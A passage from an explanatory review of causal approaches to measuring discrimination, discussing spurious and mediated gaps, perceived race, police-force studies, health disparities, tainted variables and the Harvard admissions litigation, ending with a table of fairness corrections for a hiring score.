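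Age accounts for most of the spurious part. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, compare the risk for white defendants with the risk if race were white for everybody. The figure for white defendants is 2.6 points lower, and age explains about 85% of the difference, with sex explaining the rest. (This paper reverses the sign that the two used for the same quantity in their earlier work.)

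*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) estimates that removing the spurious effect would shrink the racial gap in predictions by 3 points, that removing the indirect effect would shrink it by 5, and that the direct effect plays almost no role in the predictions.

Three papers set imaginary legal proceedings around this dataset, and each uses a different norm:

- In Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, the court allows the spurious effect but not the direct or indirect effects.
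- In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, a team of investigators proposes to remove the direct and spurious effects and keep the indirect one.
- In *Mind the Gap*, the court allows both the indirect and the spurious effects.

With the estimates from *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* and the same causal diagram, the discriminatory part of the gap would be about 5 points under the first norm, 3 under the second and close to zero under the third.

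Redrawing this diagram is harder to justify than redrawing the one about religion and district, because race cannot change anyone's age. But the dataset covers only people who were arrested, and race might affect how young people are when the police first arrest them. Part of the association between race and age could then come from policing. This makes it harder to decide whether the resulting part of the gap is free of discrimination than the word "spurious" suggests.

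### Can a spurious gap be discriminatory?

In this literature, a "spurious" disparity is still a real difference in outcomes. The 12 points in the hiring example amount to 60 fewer jobs among the 500 minority applicants. The dispute is about whether that loss counts as religious discrimination if religion did not cause it.

Binkytė, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, imagine an automated hiring system that people suspect of political bias. Richer candidates tend to be more conservative, and they also get into better universities and can afford more training. The system will therefore select more conservatives even if it ignores politics. Binkytė and colleagues conclude that this part of the gap in selection "should not count as discrimination", because it comes from wealth rather than political belief.

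The hiring example shows the appeal of this view. In both the majority and the minority, applicants from the poorer district are 30 percentage points less likely to get a job than those from the richer one. Majority applicants from the poorer district have the same complaint about bad schools as minority applicants, and calling their shared disadvantage religious discrimination would seem to leave the majority applicants out.

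The main argument for counting such gaps comes from the law on indirect discrimination, which *Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) quotes. Under the UK Equality Act 2010, an employer discriminates indirectly by applying a "provision, criterion or practice" that puts people who share a protected characteristic "at a particular disadvantage", unless the employer can justify it. The European directive on equal treatment of men and women at work has a similar test, and the American test for disparate impact also depends on what a particular practice causes.

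These tests concern the effect of the practice, not why the groups already differed. If the firm prefers applicants from good schools, that preference lowers the minority's hiring rate whether religion determined where people lived or where they lived determined their religion. The wording that Regoli and colleagues quote does not require anyone to show that religion caused the difference in schooling. The firm may still have a defence, for example that the job needs what the better schools teach.

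Binkytė and colleagues are right that a spurious gap is not an effect of the protected attribute. But they go further and conclude that the gap is not discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with the legal tests for indirect discrimination. Their conclusion fits direct discrimination much better. Regoli and colleagues add that researchers do not agree on which indirect mechanisms are unjust, so the legal wording does not settle the moral question.

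Plečko and Bareinboim name both positions. An outcome has "causal fairness" if the protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on it, and is "totally fair" if it also has no spurious association with the attribute. If the firm stopped penalising minority applicants, its hiring would be causally fair on the sociologist's diagram but not totally fair, because the 12-point gap would remain. Their procedure for testing data treats a spurious gap as evidence of disparate impact unless the analyst has listed the confounders as a business necessity. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also counts such gaps, reporting racial bias in COMPAS scores "through a spurious path".

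Another example from Plečko and Bareinboim suggests that no single rule will suit every spurious gap. A start-up hires accountants on the basis of a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones, but the women who apply are younger because women tend to leave the profession earlier. An indirect effect of 14 points in the women's favour cancels a spurious effect of 14 points against them, so the firm hires both sexes at the same rate. Plečko and Bareinboim think the spurious effect might be acceptable if the women left willingly for other careers, but unfair if bad conditions drove them out. The firm's diagram would have the same two-headed arrow between sex and age in both cases, so an analyst would have to find out why the women left before judging the spurious effect.

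Both sides can object to screening people by address, but for different reasons. When Binkytė and colleagues add home address to their hiring example, they draw it as a mediator, since political views may influence where people live. They call the path through it unacceptable because an employer can't justify rejecting people for their address. Plečko and Bareinboim treat location as a confounder when they discuss redlining. They point out that race or religion can be associated with where people live for historical reasons, without claiming that either affects the other. They can still object to redlining because they are willing to count spurious gaps as discrimination. If Binkytė and colleagues had drawn address as a confounder, they would have had to clear the employer under their own rule.

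## Does the answer depend on when race or sex is taken to act?

The housing researcher and the sociologist could not settle whether religion affected where people grew up or the other way round. They would disagree less if they studied the effect of the interviewer's perception of religion instead. Suppose an interviewer learns an applicant's religion from the application form. The applicant has already grown up in one district or the other, so the interviewer's perception cannot affect district, and district is not a mediator for either researcher. Both would adjust for it, and both would find that perceived religion puts minority applicants at a 10-percentage-point disadvantage, provided that the interviewers use no other information that differs between the groups.

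Many variables change roles depending on when race or sex is taken to act. If the cause is being born female, education is a mediator, because a girl's sex can affect her schooling. If the cause is a recruiter's perception that an applicant is a woman, her education is a confounder, because her actual sex affects both her education and the recruiter's perception, and her education affects the decision. The role of an interview score depends on whether the recruiter forms that perception before or after the interview.

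| Cause under study | Education | Interview score |
|---|---|---|
| Being born female | Mediator | Mediator |
| A recruiter's perception of sex on reading the résumé | Confounder | Mediator |
| A manager's perception of sex when making the final choice | Confounder | Confounder |

### Perception as the cause

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), the legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin argue for studying perceptions of race and sex. They explain that research on the effects of race and sex themselves faces two problems. The first is that experimenters can't assign a person's race or sex. The second is post-treatment bias: nearly everything researchers know about a person is determined after birth, so adjusting for it may remove part of the effect they want to measure. Greiner and Rubin argue that studying perceptions avoids both problems,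 because an experimenter can change a perception and it happens at a particular time.

Race or sex is usually taken to act when the decision-maker first perceives it, according to Greiner in *Timing Is Everything*. An analyst can adjust for anything fixed earlier, but not for anything the perception may have influenced.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, apply this idea to algorithms and ask analysts to specify the timing and nature of the change they have in mind. Their example of timing is a firm whose interviewers give one group unfairly low scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply, 60 of the men and 40 of the women pass the interview, and a manager then hires everyone who passes. The effect on hiring is 20 percentage points if the cause is the interviewers' perception of sex, but zero if the cause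 is the manager's perception, because the manager's decisions depend only on the interview results.

People infer race from several clues, so it matters which one an experimenter changes. Changing the name on a résumé shows how employers respond to names. Changing the applicant's zip code might give a different result, even if both changes led employers to the same belief about the applicant's race.

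Researchers can use experiments to study perceptions of race or sex. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments on how prosecutors decide whether to charge people after an arrest. Researchers hid the suspect's race in real police reports in one experiment and varied it in imaginary cases in the other. Neither experiment found much sign of racial bias.

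This approach also suits the law on disparate treatment, which concerns how a particular employer or official treated someone. Under it, "everything else" in the Carson test can mean everything fixed before the employer perceived the employee's race.

Without an experiment, the approach still needs strong assumptions. The analyst has to measure every factor that affects the decision and differs between the groups. The groups also have to overlap on these factors. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that if all the women who apply have doctorates and all the men have only master's degrees, nobody can separate the effect of sex from that of education. They add that one decision must not influence the next. A recruiter who has just seen three outstanding women may look more favourably on the fourth, or may decide to hire a man.

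### What happened before the decision

Greiner accepts that the approach works only if "we're willing to exonerate the decision maker" for whatever happened before the first perception. He thinks the law usually does this for employers, who are not responsible for the schools their applicants attended. But he doubts that a university should be able to give women's sports less money because its female students show less interest in sport. Earlier stereotypes probably shaped that interest, and the law may expect the university to counteract them. An analyst who adjusted for students' interest would be assuming that the university has no such duty.

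Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe a trade-off in choosing the moment when race or sex is perceived. Choosing a later moment lets the analyst adjust for more variables, which makes it more believable that the remaining gap comes from the perception, but it also hides more of the earlier discrimination.

The losses can add up along a chain of decisions. A school might keep minority pupils out of advanced classes, a university might admit only students who took those classes, and an employer might hire only that university's graduates. Studies of the university and the employer would then find no effect of perceived race, even though the school's discrimination still determines who gets the jobs. If the school's records no longer exist, researchers may not find discrimination at any stage.

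Some gaps, such as those in health between black and white Americans, have no single decision-maker behind them. Epidemiologists who study these gaps often run a regression on race and socioeconomic status, and then have to explain what the coefficient for race means. In *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions Adjusting for Confounding and Mediating Variables* (2014), Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson start from the fact that history has linked race to the circumstances into which children are born. When the regression adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life, they interpret the coefficient as the gap that would remain if the groups had the same early circumstances. When it also adjusts for adult socioeconomic status, they divide the gap into a part that equalising adult status would remove and a part that would persist.

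Under this interpretation, we imagine changing people's circumstances but not their race. For the firm in the earlier example, this means giving minority applicants the majority's mix of childhood districts. Their hiring rate would rise from 32% to 44%, closing 12 points of the gap and leaving 10. The housing researcher and the sociologist can both accept these figures, because the figures depend on how district affects hiring and not on why the groups lived in different districts.

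The calculation assumes that the regression captured the true effect of district. If families in the richer district also pushed their children harder at school, placing other children in that district would close less of the gap than calculated. It also leaves the remaining 10 points unexplained, which could come from discrimination or something missing from the records.

VanderWeele and Robinson also consider a more ambitious interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of a person's skin colour, their parents' skin colour, genetic background and cultural context. For this interpretation, one must be able to imagine changing each of these factors, and the analyst must adjust for everything that confounds their effects. The more modest interpretation is easier to defend, and a government can use it to estimate how much it might gain by reducing inequality early in life.

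### The dispute over police records

Timing is also central to the dispute about New York's police stop records. Knox and colleagues argued that these records can hide discrimination in the use of force because they leave out people whom officers encountered but did not stop.

In an invented example, officers have 100 encounters with black civilians and 100 with white civilians. In each group, 60 encounters are serious and 40 are minor. The officers stop everyone in the serious encounters but only the black civilians in the minor ones.

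| | Black civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Force in serious encounters | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Force in minor encounters | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0 of 40 (no stops) |
| Force in recorded stops | 20 of 100 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Force in all encounters | 20 of 100 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |

In the records, officers use force in 20% of stops of both black and white civilians. But they use force more often against black civilians, both in serious encounters and across all encounters. The recorded rates are equal because minor stops lower the average for black civilians, while similar encounters with white civilians go unrecorded.

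One way to correct for this is to put the missing encounters back. Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, build on the work of Knox and colleagues and give this formula:

Effect of race on force = F₁ − (1 − ρ) × F₀

F₁ and F₀ are the rates of force in recorded stops of minority and white civilians. Among encounters that could lead to a stop, ρ is the share in which officers would stop a minority civilian but not a white one. In the example, ρ is 0.4, and the effect is 20 − 0.6 × 20 = 8 percentage points.

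The stop records do not contain ρ. Knox and colleagues used earlier research on New York to estimate it at about a third, and the nearly fourfold increase in their estimate depends on that figure. They also assumed that officers record every stop, use force only on people they stop, and never stop anyone only for being white. Their other main assumption is that the race of the civilian an officer meets is as good as random in otherwise similar circumstances.

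Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, show that the average effect of race among the people stopped can be misleading if officers sometimes stop people only for being white. This average could then suggest that officers favoured black civilians, even if they discriminated against them both in making stops and in using force.

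Zhao and colleagues avoid that assumption by estimating a ratio for all encounters, including those in which an officer merely sees someone and does nothing. They multiply the ratio of the two groups' rates of force in recorded stops by a correction factor:

Correction factor = (odds that a stopped person is black) ÷ (odds that a person the police encounter is black)

In the New York records, officers were 1.29 times as likely to use force on the black people they stopped as on the white people. After the correction, the risk of force in an encounter was between 13.6 and 32.3 times as high for black people as for white people.

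These differences are very large, but they depend on the racial mix of the people police encounter, which nobody has recorded. Zhao and colleagues used population and police-contact surveys instead, and the result more than doubled depending on which survey they chose. The figures also don't account for where encounters happen. If officers spend more time in black neighbourhoods, black people will make up more of their encounters than the surveys suggest, and the true ratio will be lower. Zhao and colleagues accept that the estimates may be too high, but consider it highly implausible that such problems explain the whole difference.

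### Two decision-makers or one

Knox and colleagues suggested that their criticism applied to many other studies of discrimination. Gaebler and colleagues replied that whether it applies depends on whose perception the researcher is studying. In a charging decision, the arrest happens after the officer perceives the suspect's race but before the prosecutor does. The prosecutor's perception therefore could not have influenced who is included in a study limited to people under arrest.

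The method relies on an assumption called subset ignorability, which concerns arrested people whose cases look the same in the data. If the prosecutor saw them all as the same race, those actually seen as black would have to be as likely to be charged as those actually seen as white. This holds if the data include everything other than race that influences the prosecutor. The researcher does not need to know why the officer made the arrest.

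Gaebler and colleagues simulated arrests in which officers discriminated both in making arrests and in writing reports. When the analysis included the officer's report, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect of the prosecutor's perception, as they should. When the report was left out, between 1% and 30% did.

They then studied 25,918 felony arrests of black and white people in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the black suspects and 50% of the white ones. After adjusting for criminal history, the alleged offence and other facts of the case, they found that the rate for black suspects was 0.8 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding a missing factor about as informative as criminal history would not have changed the direction of the result, but adding one as informative as the alleged offence could have. In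 an extreme case, the adjusted rate could have been more than 13 points higher for black suspects. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that race had a limited effect on charging. That conclusion is reasonable if the missing evidence, such as forensic results, is much less important than the offence itself.

Even a correct estimate would cover only the prosecutors' part in any discrimination. In the simulation, an officer's false report counts as an ordinary fact of the case because the officer wrote it before the prosecutor saw it. The county's drug possession cases raise a similar problem. Prosecutors charged black and white suspects at nearly the same rate, but 62% of those charged were black, far above the black share of the county's population. Gaebler and colleagues say this could be an unjustified disparate impact even if the prosecutors were impartial.

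Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that studies of police force are difficult because the same officer makes the stop and decides whether to use force. They suggest that a researcher can sometimes separate two perceptions by one person, as when an officer stops a driver after glimpsing their skin colour and then reads a name on the licence that suggests a different race. But an officer who has already seen someone's race usually has no later occasion to perceive it afresh. Knox and colleagues' criticism therefore remains strong for police force, the subject of their own work, while Gaebler and colleagues have a good answer for prosecutors, provided the case files are nearly complete.

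Leavitt and colleagues have since questioned another part of the argument that police discriminate in their use of force, the assumption that the race of the civilian an officer meets is as good as random. Officers who use force more readily may also patrol streets where more minority civilians live. This would produce a racial gap in force even if each officer treated civilians of all races alike.

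Their analysis covers New York stops of males aged 17 to 26 from 2003 to 2013. Within similar patrol contexts, officers used force on minority civilians 2.3 percentage points more often than on white civilians. Leavitt and colleagues tested how far the odds of meeting a minority civilian could vary between encounters in the same context before this gap stopped being evidence of discrimination. If officers did not discriminate in making stops, a 6% difference in the odds would be enough. If ρ was 0.34, the difference would have to be about 33%.

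When Leavitt and colleagues used census data to limit how much the odds could vary in each area, the threshold rose to about 37%, which is still modest. It is the difference between a 50% and a 58% chance that the civilian is from a minority. The census data also show that most encounters took place in areas mixed enough to allow such differences, but not that patrols actually differed in this way. Leavitt and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence that officers did not discriminate.

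Leavitt and colleagues define race as the status a civilian has before meeting the officer. They reject the officer's classification because officers record it only for people they stop, and the study also has to cover people they let pass. On this definition, the officer's perception is a mediator between the civilian's race and the use of force.

An even earlier starting point would make the choice of patrol area part of the effect of race. Gaebler and colleagues argue that no starting point is natural, since police may patrol a neighbourhood because of its racial makeup. They don't think even birth is the earliest possible starting point, because the race of a child's parents came before it.

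### What does a decision-maker perceive?

All these designs assume that researchers know what it means to perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that knowing this requires a theory of race, which most researchers never provide.

They explain the problem with an imaginary society that divides people into witches and "muggles". An anthropologist shows people there a woman moving her lips and waving a small stick. Half see her with warts and a pointed hat, and half see her without warts and in a flat hat. The first group may see a witch casting a spell, while the second sees a woman talking to herself and moving a branch. The groups would then differ in what action they see, and not only in whether they believe the woman is a witch, as the anthropologist might assume. To know which comparison the experiment makes, the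 anthropologist has to know what witches mean in that society.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think race works in a similar way. They cite research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when a black man did it than when a white man did. Other studies found that names common among black Americans lead people to assume someone is poor or has a criminal record. If such beliefs are part of perceiving someone as black, a researcher who adjusts for them removes part of the effect of perceived race.

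A researcher might still have a reason to adjust for them, such as the view that employers can fairly treat applicants with different criminal records differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this is a moral view, not a finding about perception. They don't reject statistical tests of discrimination, but they want researchers to state and defend their theory of race and their view of fair treatment.

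The best available answer is to study a specific cue. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose dividing race into elements and measuring the effect of exposure to a racial cue. An experimenter who changes only the name on a résumé does not need to know everything the name makes employers think. If an employer assumes from the name that the applicant is poor and rejects the application, that rejection is part of the name's effect.

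Hu and Kohler-Hausmann anticipate this answer and say that measuring responses to a cue differs from measuring the effect of perceived race. They are right that the result is narrower, since an employer's response to one name may not show how they treat black applicants in general. But the result can still be good evidence of disparate treatment, because the employer has treated otherwise identical applications differently.

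The experimenter also has to decide what should be identical between applicants. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) points out that these experiments give the fictional applicants Greg and Jamal the same résumé but do not match their favourite colours. The experimenters have assumed that employers should treat people with the same résumé alike, whatever colours they like. Few people would dispute that moral assumption, so relying on it does little to weaken this kind of experiment.

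The objection is much more serious for police records, where researchers cannot change a cue and have to adjust for what officers wrote. In *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference*, Hu asks whether reports of "furtive movements" or a "sense of threat" are independent of race. If an officer finds the same gesture more threatening when a black man makes it, the report is partly an effect of the officer's perception of race. A researcher studying that officer would then be adjusting for a mediator, though one studying the prosecutor can adjust for the report because it was written before the prosecutor read it.

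## When is a gap that runs through a mediator fair?

People who agree that a variable is a mediator may still disagree about whether the gap it carries is fair. Consider three gaps:

- A university admits a smaller share of women than of men because more women apply to departments that reject most applicants, as happened at Berkeley in 1973.
- A program that predicts reoffending gives black defendants higher scores because they have more prior convictions on average.
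- A firm promotes fewer women because more of them have taken career breaks to look after children.

All three cases fit the diagram A → M → Y, where M is the department, the convictions or the career break. People who call such a path permissible usually say that individuals chose M for themselves, that M is relevant to the decision, that the decision-maker is not responsible for the difference in M, or that the difference did not come from injustice. Relevance concerns the second arrow, M → Y, while choice and injustice concern the first, A → M, where the groups come to differ. Responsibility depends on who controls the process each arrow represents.

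### Choice and relevance

The argument from choice is strongest for choice of department. Applicants decide for themselves whether to apply to English or engineering, and a university that respects their preferences will have more women in some subjects than in others. But a girl whose school steered her away from mathematics can't easily choose engineering later. A woman who hears that a department treats its female students badly may apply elsewhere, in which case the university's conduct helps produce the difference.

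People who commit crimes usually choose to, but a conviction also depends on the police and the courts. If officers search black drivers more often than white drivers, black drivers will end up with more drug convictions even if both groups carry drugs equally often. Choice can justify only the part of the gap that comes from different conduct. Career breaks are even harder to judge, because unfair pay can influence a woman's real choice to take one. A couple may decide together that the lower earner will stay at home, and if employers underpay women, that will more often be the woman.

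A gap is also not fair just because it results from people's choices. People can choose their religion, but the law forbids employers from penalising them for it. An employer who penalises a choice needs a further reason, usually that the choice is relevant to the job.

The exception in American disparate impact law for practices a business needs is also based on relevance. According to Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), the company must still adopt an alternative if the plaintiff can find one that meets the same need with less disparate impact.

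That condition matters for career breaks. A programmer who has been away for five years may have fallen behind, so the break is somewhat relevant. But the firm could test programmers' current skills instead. It would then pass women who had kept up during a break and fail men who had fallen behind without taking one. Knowing the length of a break would add little to the test results.

Whether a conviction is relevant depends on the decision. An employer can reasonably keep someone with a recent fraud conviction away from its accounts, but a teenage conviction for cannabis has almost no bearing on that job. Past convictions are relevant to predicting reoffending, but they can still reflect discrimination by others. Traag and Waltman imagine a society in which race has no effect on crime but does affect who goes to jail. A prediction of crime based only on behaviour would treat the races alike,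 but adding jail records would make it treat them differently. The records might still make the prediction more accurate overall, because people who commit crimes are more likely to have been in jail.

Relevance is judged differently when the mediator is a department rather than a qualification. The university has to explain why the subjects that women prefer have fewer places per applicant. Laboratory space or demand for graduates might be a good reason, but a habit of funding the subjects that men prefer would not be.

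Phenomenal World also gives a reason to doubt that relevance alone decides whether a gap is fair. Résumé experiments compare Greg with Jamal, not Katie with Claire, although an employer who preferred Katies to Claires would be acting just as irrationally. The first comparison is important because of the history behind the names. If discrimination is wrong for reasons other than irrationality, a firm can't prove its decisions are fair just by showing that they are rational.

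### Responsibility and injustice

The other two grounds often support opposite conclusions. A firm can truthfully say that it did not decide who looks after its employees' children, and an employee can truthfully answer that the arrangement results from unfair expectations. The firm's defence is weaker if it holds important meetings in the evening or offers parental leave only to mothers. This defence is also weaker for a criminal court than for a private employer, because the police who made the earlier arrests and the judge who uses the record both act for the state.

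The most demanding test is whether injustice produced the mediator. Unequal schools affect who becomes a doctor, so a hospital that hires only qualified surgeons will pass on the effects of that inequality. Few people would want the hospital to drop the requirement. It seems better to say the gap among surgeons is unfair but the hospital's rule is not.

Traag and Waltman define a bias as a direct causal effect that is unjustified, and a disparity as a direct or indirect effect that includes a bias. In the diagram, there is a disparity of A in Y if at least one arrow on a causal path from A to Y is a bias. The hospital therefore has no racial bias in its hiring, but there is a racial disparity in who gets hired because of a bias in the schools. Whether an arrow is justified is an ethical question, and Traag and Waltman say it cannot be answered with data.

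In a chain, a bias on either arrow makes the gap unfair. Traag and Waltman place the bias in Griggs on the second arrow, from diploma to job, because the work did not require a diploma. They call this a diploma bias that produced a racial disparity. With redlining, the bias could be on either arrow or both.

Where the bias lies determines which remedies can work. In another of their examples, women do more childcare than men for unjustified reasons, and people who do more childcare are less likely to be hired. Efforts to stop recruiters from favouring men would achieve nothing, since on this diagram recruiters don't respond to sex. A quota would bring in more women, but it would help women without children and reduce the chances of men who look after children. Traag and Waltman still think quotas may be justified when the original injustice is in the past and nobody can correct it directly.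 Someone who thinks employers shouldn't penalise carers would mark the arrow from childcare to hiring as a bias too, and might prefer to forbid questions about childcare.

These definitions are hard to apply when a single arrow is only partly justified. The arrow from race to prior convictions, for example, may combine differences in conduct with differences in policing. An analyst would have to add a variable for offences actually committed, which is seldom recorded, to separate the biased part of the effect from the rest.

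### Allowable differences in health care

Epidemiologists have developed an approach that sorts variables rather than arrows. John Jackson (2021), in *Meaningful Causal Decompositions in Health Equity Research*, asks researchers to state which covariates are "allowable", meaning that differences in them are a fair reason for outcomes to differ. The disparity is the gap that remains between groups with the same allowable covariates, c:

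Disparity = Σ [E(Y | A=a₁, c) − E(Y | A=a₀, c)] × P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of a standard population with the values c. Non-allowable covariates do not appear in the formula, so they still differ between the groups as they do in life, and any gap they produce counts towards the disparity.

The Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the American government on health, had already drawn such a line in *Unequal Treatment* (2003). Its definition of a disparity in health care excludes differences that come from clinical need or patients' preferences, but not those that come from income. (The wording also sets aside "access-related factors", which could be read to cover what patients can afford, but researchers who apply the definition have usually counted gaps that arise through income.)

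Suppose 54% of white patients and 39% of black patients with a heart condition have an operation. Four points of the 15-point gap arise because a larger share of white patients need the operation, and 6 because a larger share can pay for it. The other 5 points have no recorded explanation.

| What the analyst holds equal | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points |
| Clinical need | 11 points |
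| Clinical need and income | 5 points |

The disparity is 11 points under the Institute's definition. A researcher who routinely adds income to the regression will report 5 points, and may not realise they are treating it as fair for poorer patients to go without the operation.

The definition still has the problem with choice. If black patients more often decline surgery because hospitals have treated their relatives badly, excluding their preferences will remove part of the effect of that mistreatment from the measured gap. The allowable covariates also depend on the decision, since low income is a good reason to deny someone a large mortgage but a poor reason to deny them an operation.

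### Tainted variables

American courts face a similar choice in lawsuits over pay. Suppose a university pays female professors less than male ones, and its expert shows that the gap disappears among professors of the same rank. The women reply that the university promotes men sooner. If they are right, rank is a mediator that carries the university's own discrimination, and controlling for it hides part of the discrimination they are suing over. Lawyers call such a control a tainted variable, and a court may reject it.

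Plaintiffs have to do more than raise the possibility that a control is tainted by discrimination. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York at New Paltz* (1989), a federal appeals court accepted academic rank as a control because the female professors had not shown that discrimination affected promotions there. The taint also has to come from the employer, which makes the doctrine narrower than a general test for injustice. Unfair expectations at home may explain a woman's career break, but they would not usually taint it as a control in a case against her employer.

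Leaving out a tainted variable has a drawback. Rank also reflects research and teaching, and if men and women at the university differ in these, the resulting difference in pay may appear as an effect of sex in a model without rank.

### The personal rating at Harvard

This dilemma divided the experts in the best-known American case on university admissions. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to affirmative action, sued Harvard in 2014, alleging, among other things, that it intentionally discriminated against Asian American applicants. The economist Peter Arcidiacono was the group's expert, and the economist David Card was Harvard's.

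The raw admission rates showed no disadvantage for Asian Americans. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) reports that Harvard admitted 5.13% of Asian American applicants and 4.89% of white ones, excluding recruited athletes, children of alumni and staff, and applicants connected to donors. The group complained that Asian Americans should have done even better. Among these applicants, 60% of Asian Americans and 45% of white people received one of the top two academic ratings.

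Asian Americans did worse on the personal rating, which admissions officers gave for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness. About 18% of them received a 1 or a 2, the best scores, compared with 21% of white applicants. The differences were larger among applicants with similar grades and test scores. In the top tenth by those measures, 22% of Asian Americans received a 1 or a 2, compared with 30% of white applicants, 34% of Hispanic applicants and 47% of black applicants.

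Arcidiacono left this rating out of his main model because he believed race affected it. He and his colleagues point out that Asian Americans were stronger on the recorded characteristics that went with a high personal rating, yet received lower ratings. The four groups also ranked in the same order on the personal rating as on the overall rating, in which Harvard openly took race into account. Alumni interviewers gave Asian American and white applicants almost the same personal ratings, and a similar analysis of the University of North Carolina found no difference between the two groups in its personal rating. Arcidiacono and his colleagues warn that if courts accept such a control, any employer could discriminate by inventing a rating and using it to mark people down.

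Card included the rating because it contained information that the other variables lacked, such as signs of leadership or grit in an applicant's essays. A model without the rating may attribute to race an effect of those qualities, an error called omitted variable bias. The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020) defended Card's choice and argued that nobody had produced compelling evidence that race determined the ratings. Another filing in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* also defended Card's analysis, arguing that an analyst should include the rating unless there was a persuasive reason to exclude it.

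Arcidiacono's main model gave an average penalty of 1.02 percentage points for being Asian American rather than white. About 5% of these applicants got in, so removing the penalty would have raised their chances by about a fifth. Adding the personal rating to the model reduced the penalty to 0.54 points, which was still statistically significant. Card's model gave a slight negative effect that was not statistically significant, and in three of the six years the effect was slightly positive.

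The personal rating therefore explains only part of the disagreement. The experts made several other choices, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) considered one by one:

| Modelling choice | Arcidiacono | Card | The court preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included | To consider results both ways |
| Athletes, children of alumni and staff, and applicants on special interest lists | Left out | Included | Card |
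| Six years of applications | Combined | Modelled year by year | Card |
| Parents' occupation, intended career and staff interviews | Left out | Included | Card |
| Letting the effect of race vary with economic disadvantage | Yes | No | Arcidiacono |

With the court's preferred choices, the effect of being Asian American was slightly negative whether or not the model included the personal rating, but the effect was statistically significant only when the rating was left out. The average penalty was well under one percentage point in both versions.

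### What the courts decided

The judge, Allison Burroughs, accepted much of the evidence about the rating. Harvard had offered no competing regression, and she found that Asian Americans received lower personal ratings than white applicants under any reasonable set of controls. She also wrote that the difference had not been fully explained. But she thought Arcidiacono's model overstated the effect of race. It couldn't account for the content of essays and letters, and she found credible the testimony of admissions officers, who made their decisions together, that they saw no discrimination.

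The judge concluded that most of the difference probably came from real differences between applicants or from the materials schools sent Harvard, including teachers' recommendations. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white applicants and 37% of Asian Americans had very strong recommendations. Biased teachers were one possible reason, but she held that Harvard's officers were not responsible for what the letters contained.

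The personal rating would be a mediator between race and admission whether admissions officers marked applicants down for being Asian American or teachers wrote weaker letters about Asian American pupils. But when the District Court discussed whether race directly caused the ratings, it counted only causes "internal to the Harvard admissions process". Like the doctrine of tainted variables, this approach depends on what the decision-maker is responsible for. Under Traag and Waltman's definitions, biased letters would create a racial disparity in admissions even if every Harvard admissions officer was impartial.

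The letters are not a complete explanation, because Arcidiacono's model already included Harvard's numerical scores for them. They could account for the remaining difference only through details those scores missed. The evidence that race influenced the rating is therefore fairly strong. But leaving the rating out would not necessarily give the best estimate, because the rating also recorded qualities that Harvard could legitimately value. If the difference in ratings comes partly from bias and partly from real differences in those qualities, a model that includes the rating will understate the penalty and one that omits it will overstate it. The penalty would then lie between 0.54 and 1.02 points under Arcidiacono's other assumptions, and would be smaller under the court's.

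Burroughs acknowledged that unconscious bias might have had a slight effect, but she found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans and ruled for Harvard. She wrote that the statistics could describe the difference but not explain it. Harvard Magazine's *Appeals Court Rules in Harvard’s Favor in Admissions Lawsuit* reports that the appeals court found no error in her decision.

In June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard on a different ground, holding that the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The majority objected that the programs had no measurable goals or clear end point, relied on racial stereotypes and used race to some applicants' disadvantage. Kettles and Yuan point out in *Did Harvard Intentionally Discriminate?* that the ruling did not mention the claim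 of intentional discrimination against Asian Americans and left the lower court's finding in place.

The Supreme Court never decided whether the personal rating belonged in the model. It did not need to, because Harvard admitted that race could directly affect its decisions, mainly in favour of black and Hispanic applicants. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet told Kettles and Yuan that, by the majority's reasoning, using race in this way was discrimination "almost by definition".

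## Which fairness correction follows from which diagram?

Suppose the firm that received 1,000 applications now wants software to score future applicants. It trains the software on its past decisions, so each score estimates the chance that the firm's interviewers would have hired that person. If the software uses religion and childhood district, it reproduces the old hiring rates, including the 22-point gap between the majority and the minority. The firm could correct the scores in several ways:

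| Applicants | Uncorrected | Religion deleted | Averaged over religion | Same score for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, richer district | 60% | 56.7% | 55% | 43% |
| Majority, poorer district | 30% | 22.5% | 25% | 43% |
| Minority, richer district | 50% | 56.7% | 55% | 43% |
| Minority, poorer district | 20% | 22.5% | 25% | 43% |
| Gap in average score | 22 points | 13.7 points | 12 points | 0 |

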